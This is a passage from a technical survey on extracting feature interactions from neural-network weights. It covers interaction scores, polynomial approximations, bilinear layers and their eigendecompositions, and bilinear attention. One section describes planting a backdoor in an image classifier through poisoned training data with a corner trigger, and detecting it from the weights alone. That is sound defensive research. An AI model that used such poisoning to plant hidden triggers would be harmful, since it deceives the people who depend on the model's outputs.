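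They proved that if PID finds a set both before and after a small change in the weights, the set's score changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. The guarantee is loose because, with their settings, the constant of proportionality is 12 times the number of first-layer units, or 1,680 for their main networks.

On the same trained networks, PID had an average AUC of 0.957 and NID had 0.951, a difference much smaller than the variation in the results. NID's AUC had been 0.92 in the original experiments, so retraining the networks mattered more than changing the scoring method. PID also discards signs, so it can't distinguish the two networks in the cancellation example. Because PID compares raw weight sizes across layers, rescaling a ReLU unit can change its scores without changing the function.

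### Checking whether an interaction is stable

A network can also learn interactions from noise, and even a perfect reading of its weights would include them. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) presents Diamond, which adds decoy features that resemble the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. Diamond uses the scores of interactions involving decoys to help set a cutoff that limits the share of false discoveries. It kept this share under control with several interaction scores, including ones specific to the type of model.

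In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) class NID among the methods that rank interactions but leave the user to choose the cutoff. Their alternative, LENS, trains two models on separate data and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces the first one's pattern at a meaningful strength. On French motor insurance data, the interaction between a vehicle's age and its region ranked fifth in the first model, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. The second model reproduced 78% of the strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand.

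On ten synthetic benchmarks, LENS found 91% of the interactions large enough to matter without selecting any false pairs, while Diamond found 45%. LENS uses only the models' predictions, so weights that cancel out can't cause errors. But it tests pairs after averaging over the other features, so it would miss the interaction in x₁x₂x₃ if the features are independent and average zero. NID can detect that interaction if the three features share a first-layer unit.

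## Standard feedforward networks: conversion into polynomials

NID ranks interactions but gives neither their signs nor their coefficients. To get those from an ordinary feedforward network, we can replace its activation function with a polynomial. Everything else is weighted sums, so the whole network becomes a polynomial in its inputs, whose coefficients we can compute from the weights. The result is an approximation, and the choice of polynomial depends on where we want it to be accurate. A Taylor expansion matches the activation function closely around one point, while a least-squares fit minimises the average squared error over a distribution of inputs.

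### Taylor expansion around zero

Softplus, the smoothed ReLU that appeared in restricted Boltzmann machines, has the expansion

ln(1 + eᵘ) = 0.693 + u/2 + u²/8 − u⁴/192 + …

A hidden unit's input is u = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where w₀ is the bias. Squaring u produces the term 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. If the bias is zero, the unit therefore adds ¼w₁w₂ times its output weight to the coefficient of x₁x₂.

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, derived the general formula for one hidden layer. Let vⱼ be the output weight of unit j, and let g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) be the n-th derivative of the activation function at zero. The coefficient of a product of t different features is

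Σⱼ vⱼ Σₙ [g⁽ⁿ⁾(0) / (n − t)!] · wⱼ₀ⁿ⁻ᵗ · wⱼ₁wⱼ₂…wⱼₜ,

where n runs from t up to the chosen degree. The biases can matter a lot. The expansion of tanh, u − u³/3 + …, has no even powers, so a tanh unit without a bias has triple coefficients but no pair coefficients. With a bias, the cubic term gives a pair coefficient of −2w₀w₁w₂.

ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, because its slope jumps there from 0 to 1. Around any other point, its Taylor expansion is a straight line, which contains no interactions.

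Even for smooth functions, the expansion is accurate only near zero. At u = 1, the seventh-degree expansion of tanh gives 0.746, close to the true value of 0.762. At u = 2, it gives −3.31 instead of 0.964. The cubic expansion gives −0.67 there, so adding terms increases the error. In simulations with small networks, Morala and colleagues found that higher degrees slightly lowered the average error but made it vary much more from one trained network to the next.

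### Carrying the expansion through several layers

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, extends the calculation to networks of any depth. It gives every hidden unit its own polynomial in the original features. A unit's input is a weighted sum of the polynomials from the layer below, which is easy to compute. The activation function's expansion then raises this sum to various powers, and most of the computation goes into collecting the resulting terms.

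Suppose a softplus unit receives b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, and we stop the expansion at the second power. The coefficient of x₁x₂ in the unit's output is

½b₁₂ + ¼b₁b₂.

The ½b₁₂ comes from a pair term formed in an earlier layer, and the ¼b₁b₂ comes from two single-feature terms that multiply in this layer. For larger products, NN2Poly has to list every way of dividing the variables among the factors, and x₁²x₂x₃ has 11. The same list works for x₃²x₂x₅ after relabelling, so NN2Poly needs only one list per pattern of exponents.

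The polynomial's degree grows quickly with the number of layers. Cubic expansions in four hidden layers give degree 3⁴ = 81, so at each layer NN2Poly drops every term above a chosen degree, usually two or three.

NN2Poly also requires every unit's input to stay near zero. Morala and colleagues scale the features to lie between −1 and 1, and train the network so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit, including its bias, sum to 1. If the activation function also keeps its output between −1 and 1, as tanh does, every unit's input stays in that range. The constraint must be applied during training, and it slows learning. *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024) provides software that imposes it.

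In one test, the data came from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise, and the networks had three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. With the constraint, the polynomial's predictions closely matched the network's. Averaged over ten networks, the polynomial's two largest coefficients were those of x₂x₃ and x₁, the two terms in the original formula. In a network trained without the constraint, the unit inputs spread out from layer to layer, and the polynomial's predictions did not match the network's.

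Further tests used random quadratic functions and networks with up to seven hidden layers. The conversion error of the tanh networks grew with depth. Networks with softplus or sigmoid units (the sigmoid is an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1) converted more accurately, but they were hard to train on the data.

The largest real dataset was Covertype, where the task is to predict one of seven forest types from 54 features. The network was right 71.7% of the time. A linear polynomial and a quadratic one with 1,540 terms each made the same prediction as the network in 99.3% of test cases. A cubic one with 29,260 terms did so in only 95.3%, and its squared error was about ten times the quadratic's for six of the seven forest types.

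Morala and colleagues conclude that a first- or second-degree polynomial can be enough to capture a network's behaviour on real data. But the constraint may be why such a low degree was enough. In their 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ example, it made the unit inputs shrink from layer to layer, and tanh is almost a straight line near zero. The Covertype network seems to have learned hardly any interactions, so the result is weak evidence of how well NN2Poly recovers them.

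### The best fit under an assumed distribution

A least-squares fit doesn't need derivatives at a point, so it works for ReLU. If u is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, the Hermite polynomials 1, u, u² − 1 and so on are uncorrelated, so we can find each coefficient separately. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) does this by averaging the product of the activation function and each Hermite polynomial.

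For ReLU, the first three averages are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.399. The last must be halved, because the average of (u² − 1)² is 2. The best quadratic is therefore

ReLU(u) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5u + 0.199(u² − 1) ≈ 0.199 + 0.5u + 0.199u².

The variance of ReLU(u) is ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341. The linear term accounts for 0.250 of this (73%) and the quadratic term for 0.080, so together they account for about 97%.

Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Then u is also a standard Gaussian, and u² = ½x₁² + x₁x₂ + ½x₂². The coefficient of x₁x₂ in the network's polynomial approximation is about 0.199.

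The same reasoning covers a whole hidden layer. If unit j has incoming weights wⱼ₁ and wⱼ₂ and output weight aⱼ, the coefficient of x₁x₂ in the best quadratic is

Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ₁ wⱼ₂ pⱼ(0),

where pⱼ(0) is the probability density of the unit's input at zero. The toy network of squaring units had almost the same formula, 2Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ₁wⱼ₂. The difference is that a ReLU unit counts in proportion to how often its input falls near the kink.

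This sum keeps the signs of the weights and accounts for the biases, unlike NID's score. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 0.28, but adding a bias of 3 lowers it to 0.03 because the unit is then nearly always on.

### Closed-form fits to trained networks

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived least-squares polynomial approximations to networks with one hidden layer. Their formulas cover ReLU and GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models. They want to learn about the network rather than the data, so they assume as little as possible about the inputs. Among distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has maximum entropy, meaning it requires the fewest further assumptions.

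To find the best quadratic, they need the average of φ(y)x₁x₂, where φ is the activation function and y is a unit's input. Because y and the features are jointly Gaussian, each feature can be written as xᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢy + εᵢ, where the remainder εᵢ is independent of y. Multiplying out gives

β₁β₂⟨φ(y)y²⟩ + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁)⟨φ(y)y⟩ + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))⟨φ(y)⟩.

Only averages over the single variable y remain, and these have known formulas for ReLU and GELU. (The paper prints α₁α₂ times the covariance in the last bracket, which appears to be a misprint for the sum.)

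Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one per digit. The 784 pixels have 307,720 second-degree products, and solving for all the coefficients under the mixture would require a matrix with about 95 billion entries. So they computed the coefficients for standard Gaussian inputs, where that matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by training on samples from the mixture.

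The resulting quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The fit is impressive, but the coefficients do not come purely from the weights, because the last step fitted them to samples. Belrose and Rigg also measured the fit on the mixture rather than on real digits, although people find it hard to tell the two apart.

Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the share of variance that the linear fit did not explain rose sharply, while the share that the quadratic fit did not explain stayed nearly constant, so the network was apparently learning pair interactions. For the digit three, the leading eigenvector of the quadratic coefficients gradually came to resemble a 3, and later picked up visual artefacts as the network overfitted.

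They also tested whether the linear coefficients matter to the original network. Removing the linear fit's four most important pixel directions from every image cut the network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to random guessing, though a person could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the linear terms describe what the network uses, but the experiment did not test the interaction terms.

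### Same weights, different coefficients

A fitted coefficient depends on the assumed inputs as well as on the weights. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with two independent features, the best quadratic has these coefficients:

| Distribution of each feature | Coefficient of x₁x₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 3 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 |
| −1 or +1, equally likely | 0.50 |
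| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.60 |

For (x₁ + x₂)², the coefficient is 2 in every row because the function is already a polynomial. A ReLU's coefficient depends on the input distribution, because it describes the unit's average behavior over that distribution. We therefore need to use the same distribution when comparing two networks.

The coefficients also depend on the degree of the fitted polynomial. For a standard Gaussian input, replacing a quadratic fit with a fourth-degree one changes the coefficient of u² from 0.199 to 0.299, even though the share of variance captured rises only from 97% to 99%.

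The quality of the fit depends on where the kink lies within the distribution. If a unit's input is Gaussian with variance one, lowering its mean makes the unit active less often and harder to approximate:

| Mean input | How often the unit is on | Variance captured by a line | Variance captured by a quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 97% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% | 80% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% | 35% |

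So the 97% in the worked example is close to a best case. A quadratic is a poor approximation of a unit that responds only to rare inputs, even when the assumed distribution is exactly right.

Inputs from outside the distribution cause larger errors, because a quadratic keeps growing in both directions. At u = −10, the fit 0.199 + 0.5u + 0.199u² gives about 15, while ReLU gives 0.

### How errors build up with depth

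In deeper networks, the second hidden layer receives sums of activations, which are not Gaussian even when the features are. The simplest remedy is to treat these sums as Gaussian, with the correct mean and variance, and repeat the fit.

NID missed the interaction in the two-layer network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1). With standard Gaussian features, the input to the outer ReLU has a mean of −0.20 and a variance of 0.68. Treating that input as Gaussian gives an x₁x₂ coefficient of 0.117, compared with the exact least-squares value of 0.114, so the approximation finds the interaction and loses little accuracy here.

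Such errors add up over many layers. The 2025 paper *A Gaussian integral formula for the Hermite polynomials* finds that in wide networks, the correction to the Gaussian approximation is small in any one layer but accumulates, so the approximation fails once a network is deep enough.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error by also tracking higher cumulants from layer to layer, using Hermite expansions adapted to each unit's mean and variance. It estimates a network's average output rather than its interaction coefficients, but both calculations need good approximations of the activations at every layer.

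Wu and colleagues tested random ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same computation. With four layers the factor was between 10 and 100, and with eight layers the methods fell behind sampling once they tracked cumulants up to fourth order. The guarantees also hold only for random weights. They expect that trained networks, whose weights have structure, will need a different treatment.

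### Gated layers and language models

Many recent language models use gated layers, which pass one linear function of the input through an activation function and multiply the result by a second linear function of the input. Belrose and Rigg show that their formulas extend to these layers, though they report no tests on gated layers.

A simple case is ReLU(g)·v, where g and v are independent standard Gaussians. The best quadratic approximation is 0.399v + 0.5gv, which captures 82% of the variance. The interaction between g and v comes from the linear part of the ReLU. The ReLU's curvature appears only in third-degree terms such as g²v, which a quadratic fit leaves out.

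Two gated units can also produce an exact square. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves this by adding u·ReLU(u) to (−u)·ReLU(−u), which gives u² for every u. The same works for Swish, a smooth function that many language models use in place of ReLU. Fitting a polynomial to each unit separately would leave errors that cancel when we add the two units.

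*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) instead makes a gated layer linear for one input at a time. Fixing the gate at its value for that input leaves a linear function that gives the same output as the layer for that input. This avoids assuming a distribution, but a linear function has no interaction coefficients.

Two independent preprints suggest that low-degree polynomials often fit language models poorly. Both study transformers, which most current language models use. Transformers alternate feedforward blocks with layers that combine information from different words. Both preprints fit their polynomials to recorded activations instead of deriving them from the weights.

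*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) examined all 36 feedforward blocks of three small models. The best linear map explained between 22% and 99.6% of a block's output variance. Adding a quadratic term raised this by less than one percentage point in the median block and by 13 points at most. The gains were also small in the model with gated layers, even though those layers multiply their inputs explicitly. But Whipp restricted the quadratic term to rank 16. A full quadratic in 768 inputs has about 295,000 second-degree terms for each output, so it might do considerably better.

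In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) looked at the 10% of word positions where GPT-2 small's feedforward layers depart most from a linear fit. Polynomials of degree two to seven explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. These polynomials used only 50 combinations of the 768 inputs, so they too could have missed some interactions. Balogh argues that the layers behave more like switches, with some units turning on only for exceptional inputs. That would fit the table above, where a quadratic does worst on units that are rarely on.

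## Bilinear layers: exact pairwise interactions inside a network

Converting an ordinary feedforward layer into a polynomial is approximate because its activation function isn't a polynomial. A bilinear layer has no activation function. It computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them element by element:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A third matrix, P, then combines these products into the layer's outputs. Every output is therefore exactly a quadratic polynomial in the inputs.

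A bilinear layer is a gated layer, (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx), with the activation function σ removed, which leaves (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). The popular gated layer SwiGLU uses Swish as σ. Swish is u·sigmoid(βu), usually with β = 1. Setting β to zero turns Swish into u/2 and makes the layer bilinear.

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed these layers as a way to make networks easier to understand. If the input is a sum of learned features, each a direction multiplied by its strength, then a bilinear layer's output is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. A ReLU layer's output generally can't be broken down this way, because whether a unit is on can depend on all the features together.

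Bilinear and ReLU layers also behave differently far from the training data. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that ReLU networks become linear there, so a ReLU network that approximates x₁x₂ on its training data stops doing so further out. A bilinear layer that has learned x₁x₂ computes it for every input.

### The interaction matrix

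With two inputs, a single hidden unit of a bilinear layer computes

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) = w₁v₁x₁² + (w₁v₂ + w₂v₁)x₁x₂ + w₂v₂x₂².

To study one output, we add up the contributions of all the hidden units. If unit h has weight cₕ in that output, the total is xᵀQx, where

Q = Σₕ cₕwₕvₕᵀ.

Q is the interaction matrix, and its entry Qᵢⱼ multiplies xᵢxⱼ. The same formula works for any weighted combination of outputs, called an output direction, because we can combine the weights cₕ in the same way.

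Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, only the sum Q₁₂ + Q₂₁ affects the output. We can replace both entries with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric. This discards an antisymmetric matrix, whose paired entries are opposite and cancel. Swapping W and V, for example, transposes Q but leaves its symmetric part unchanged. Each quadratic function has exactly one symmetric matrix, and the interaction coefficient of two different features is twice their entry in it.

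A squaring unit is a bilinear unit with w = v, so the formula for such units reduces to the one for the toy network. Unlike NID's score, the formula keeps the signs of the weights, so contributions that cancel in the network also cancel in the matrix.

The features can be any directions in the layer's input, not only raw inputs. For two directions d₁ and d₂, the coefficient on the product of their strengths is 2d₁ᵀQd₂. We can therefore compute exact interactions between learned features without running the layer on any data.

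If the layer has biases b and c, its output becomes

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) + c ⊙ (Wx) + b ⊙ (Vx) + b ⊙ c,

which adds linear terms and a constant. Appending a constant 1 to the input puts these into the same matrix. Without biases, the layer gives the same output for x and −x.

### From pairs to squares

For 512 inputs, an interaction matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which is too many to read one by one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, which the ICLR conference published in 2025, summarise it by its eigenvectors. As in the quadratic steps of invertible networks, the perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ and their eigenvalues λᵢ give a weighted sum of squares:

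xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)².

The output contains no products between different eigenvectors, so each contributes separately. Keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest approximation to Q with that number of terms.

For the function x₁x₂, the interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) and eigenvalues +½ and −½, which give the same two squares as in the toy network:

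x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the two squares contribute ¼ and −¼ and cancel. If both inputs are 1, they contribute 1 and 0. Two large eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore indicate that the layer multiplies two nearly perpendicular directions. A single large eigenvalue indicates that it squares one direction.

### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues first trained image classifiers made of a linear map, one bilinear layer and a second linear map that outputs a score for each class. Each digit's score gives a natural output direction, so the whole analysis uses only the weights.

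On MNIST, the leading eigenvectors looked like whole digits or parts of them. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors mostly detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

These patterns were reproducible. Across five training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

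Overfitting was visible in the weights. Without regularization, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The effect of the noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear, because Pearce and colleagues report a decrease in their main text and an increase in an appendix.

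To test whether the eigenvectors matter to the classifier, the researchers used them to build patterns that push an image towards a chosen wrong digit, without running the model. Adding these patterns to images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same patterns with their pixels shuffled. For a model trained without regularization, a pattern confined to rarely used edge pixels was enough to lower accuracy. These results are stronger evidence that the eigenvectors matter than their resemblance to digits, which depends on a person's judgement.

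If we have no output directions in mind, we can flatten the interaction matrices into one large table and find directions with singular value decomposition, which extracts the table's dominant patterns. On MNIST, the leading direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one (mainly 5).

### Recovering a hidden rule

A public interpretability challenge provided a test with a known answer. Its classifier labelled an MNIST image "true" if it resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or the same image with black and white reversed. Contestants had to work out this rule from the trained network. Earlier solvers combined several methods and needed both the dataset and a hint.

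The challenge network wasn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same task. The interaction matrix for "true" minus "false" had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target image. The other eigenvectors had much smaller eigenvalues, seemed to reflect overfitting, and disappeared with stronger regularization.

The rule suits the method unusually well because a single eigenvector can express all of it. A match with the target and a match with its negative have opposite signs, and squaring makes both positive. The classifier also needed a bias to learn the threshold between "true" and "false".

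### Interactions between dictionary features

The individual outputs of a layer inside a language model usually have no clear meaning, so we have to choose output directions another way. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and reconstruct each activation from a few of them, in this case 30. These directions are called dictionary features.

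The first language model had six layers and about 33 million parameters, and was trained on simple children's stories. One dictionary feature in layer 4 was active on words such as "not" and "never" and made words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. Pearce and colleagues call it the not-good feature.

The strongest interactions for the not-good feature were between two groups of input features, one that detected negation and one that, on its own, made words such as "bad" more likely to come next. Features from the two groups interacted strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves. The layer therefore worked roughly like an AND gate, activating the not-good feature only when features from both groups were present. This changed the expected next word from "bad" to "good".

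The feature's interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, the same pattern as in x₁x₂. Together they contribute 1.28 times the product of the input's projections onto two unit vectors. The cosine between these vectors is −0.04/1.28, or about −0.03, so they are almost perpendicular.

The approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation, which leaves more than half the variance unexplained. On inputs where the feature was active, the correlation was 0.76. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows what the method can find but not how often it works this well.

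A broader test covered features from one layer in each of three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, the best single eigenvector reached an average correlation of around 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. The correlations were generally lower on inputs where the feature was inactive, so these figures are little help in judging whether the approximation would activate a feature at the wrong time.

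The results also depended heavily on how long the autoencoder had trained. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The rows used the same language model weights and differed only in the output directions. The usual measure of an autoencoder's quality barely changed between them. The interaction matrix is exact for any output direction, but whether it is simple depends on which one we choose. So in language models, we still need data to choose which interactions to look at.

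### When eigenvectors mislead

Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, but the patterns a layer detects need not be. Suppose a layer computes

x₁² + ½(x₁ + x₂)²,

which squares two directions 45 degrees apart. The interaction matrix has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), with eigenvalues of about 1.71 and 0.29. The leading eigenvector lies halfway between the two directions, at 22.5 degrees to each. The decomposition reproduces the output exactly, but neither eigenvector is a direction that the layer's hidden units use.

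A single eigenvector can also combine several patterns. Because its contribution is squared, an input can activate it by matching either its positive or its negative part. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose two parts matched 1s with different slants. The three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image and probably cancels their effect. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would conclude that the network mistakes 4s for 1s.

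Dropping the requirement of perpendicular directions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) decomposes language-model activations into features that are quadratic functions of the activations. Many of these features need more than one direction to describe. The space spanned by the directions was stable, but the individual directions were not, so it may be safer to interpret the directions as a group than to name each one.

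### Stacking layers

One bilinear layer produces only pairwise interactions, but a second can multiply the first layer's outputs to produce higher-order ones. If the first layer outputs x₁x₂ and also x₃, which it gets by multiplying x₃ by its constant input, the second can multiply these to get x₁x₂x₃. The degree can double with each layer, as with the quadratic steps of invertible networks, and the exact coefficients soon become too numerous to list.

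In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues analysed two layers by applying the eigendecomposition twice. They found the second layer's eigenvectors for a digit, treated each as an output direction of the first layer, and then found the first layer's eigenvectors for that direction. With 300 dimensions, each digit can have up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors, and a third layer would raise this limit to 27 million.

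Each digit typically had only one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue relied on sharp strokes specific to a 6, and the one with the negative eigenvalue relied on vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject shapes that only roughly resemble a 6, but they didn't test the idea.

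Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid this growing tree by analysing all the layers together. Their main example is a network of three 256-dimensional bilinear layers that classifies photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). Each output is a polynomial of degree up to eight in 256 variables, with about 500 trillion possible coefficients, which their algorithm, ODT, never writes out.

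ODT first rewrites the layers without changing the function the network computes, so that directions at different points in the network are comparable. It then works backwards from the output to find which directions between each pair of layers contribute most to the network as a whole, and removes the least important ones. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the fourth power of their width.

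When Dooms and colleagues decomposed each layer separately, the effective number of dimensions at the four points they measured was between 83 and 229. With ODT, which takes the whole network into account, it was between 2 and 13. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

The network was simpler than its degree suggests. In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so most of the real interactions formed in the third layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace that layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were linear, and the results looked like digits. This makes the example a weak test of reading interactions that build up over several layers, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret.

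### Comparing whole models

A transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually include exponentials and a division, so even a transformer with bilinear feedforward layers isn't a polynomial. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, a method for writing an entire standard transformer as one large table of numbers, but the table depends on the input, so it doesn't give a fixed set of interaction coefficients.

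*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses bilinear attention, which replaces the usual attention weights with the product of two simpler ones, each a quadratic function of the words' activations. The layer multiplies this product by the information it moves between words, so its output is a polynomial of degree five in the activations.

They use this to measure how similar two models are from their weights alone. For two bilinear layers with one output each, no biases, and symmetric interaction matrices Q and R, the average product of their outputs over standard Gaussian inputs is

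tr(Q)·tr(R) + 2·tr(QR),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing by the corresponding sizes of Q and R gives a cosine similarity. For x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)², it is 2/√12, or about 0.58. A similarity of 1 means that the two functions are the same up to a positive factor, however different their weights are. For deeper networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do the calculation layer by layer without writing out the full polynomial.

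They tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's output when a particular trigger appears. They continued training a bilinear house-number classifier on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The backdoor then worked 96% of the time, although the classifier still got 81% of normal test images right. The table shows how sharply each measure separated versions of the model from before and after the backdoor, with higher numbers meaning a clearer separation:

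| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Weight-based similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Weight-based similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on triggered images gave the clearest signal, but an inspector wouldn't normally know the trigger. The weight-based measure identified the change and the affected digit without any images. It needed a version of the model from before the backdoor was added, and it didn't show what the trigger looked like.

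Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the measure to 101 saved versions of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention. It showed several sharp transitions during training, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. There is no known correct answer to check these transitions against, as there was for the backdoor.

The analysis is exact only if every part of the model is a polynomial. *Reading Why* (2026) swapped parts of a small polynomial text classifier to test how much this matters. Replacing the bilinear layer with a GELU layer lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.0% to 77.1%. But the contributions assigned to individual words no longer added up exactly to the classifier's score, and the agreement between its word rankings and those of human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46.

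### The cost in model quality

These methods would be of limited use if bilinear layers made models much worse. As Sharkey reports, Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that transformers with bilinear layers performed at least as well as those with ReLU or GELU layers and only slightly worse than those with SwiGLU. Those models had about 120 million parameters.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap in their six-layer model. After training on the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, and SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the difference nearly vanished, because bilinear layers are faster to compute.

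In the largest of these comparisons between models trained from scratch, *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with about 500 million parameters until they reached the same loss. Bilinear feedforward layers did about as well as SwiGLU. When the attention was bilinear too, the model needed about 4% more data, even though it had about 10% more parameters. Smaller models did much worse with the bilinear parts, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention at that size. Allowing for such problems, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention.

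The gap was larger in the stacked image classifiers. With one to four layers, the bilinear networks of Dooms and colleagues were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks, although the abstract describes the two as equally accurate.

One can also convert an existing model instead of training a new one. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses SwiGLU, and gradually lowered β to zero during further training on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3 trillion in the original training. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SwiGLU and trained on the same data, which means it gave the correct next token about 5% less probability on average. The gap was still shrinking when training ended.

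The conversion makes each feedforward layer's interactions exactly computable, but these are the new model's interactions. The training that removes the activation function also changes the weights, so the original model may have combined different features even if the two models have a similar loss.

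## Attention: when its weights are pairwise couplings

The feedforward layers of a transformer, bilinear or not, process each position in a text separately, so every interaction between two words depends on the attention layers. Standard attention isn't a polynomial. But if the attention depends only on the words' positions, a single layer becomes a well-known statistical model with only pairwise couplings, and we can read the couplings from the layer's trained weights.

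### How attention works

A transformer represents the symbol at each position as a vector. An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their outputs. To update position i, a head multiplies the vector at i by one trained matrix to get a "query", and the vector at every position j by another to get a "key". The score of position j is the dot product of the query and its key.

The head then applies softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give attention weights of 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The head also multiplies each position's vector by a third trained matrix to get a "value", then adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

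The network computes new attention weights for every text, using the three matrices that training fixed. So, despite their name, attention weights aren't weights in the sense used so far.

Many transformers learn by filling in blanks. Training hides (masks) a symbol, the network scores every possible symbol for that position, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

### The Potts model

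The Potts model extends the Ising model from two states to any number of symbols, such as the 20 amino acids in proteins. Each pair of positions i and j has its own table, whose entry Jᵢⱼ(a, b) is the coupling between symbol a at position i and symbol b at position j. Leaving out terms for single positions, the log-probability of a sequence s is

ln p(s) = Σ Jᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) + constant, summed over all pairs.

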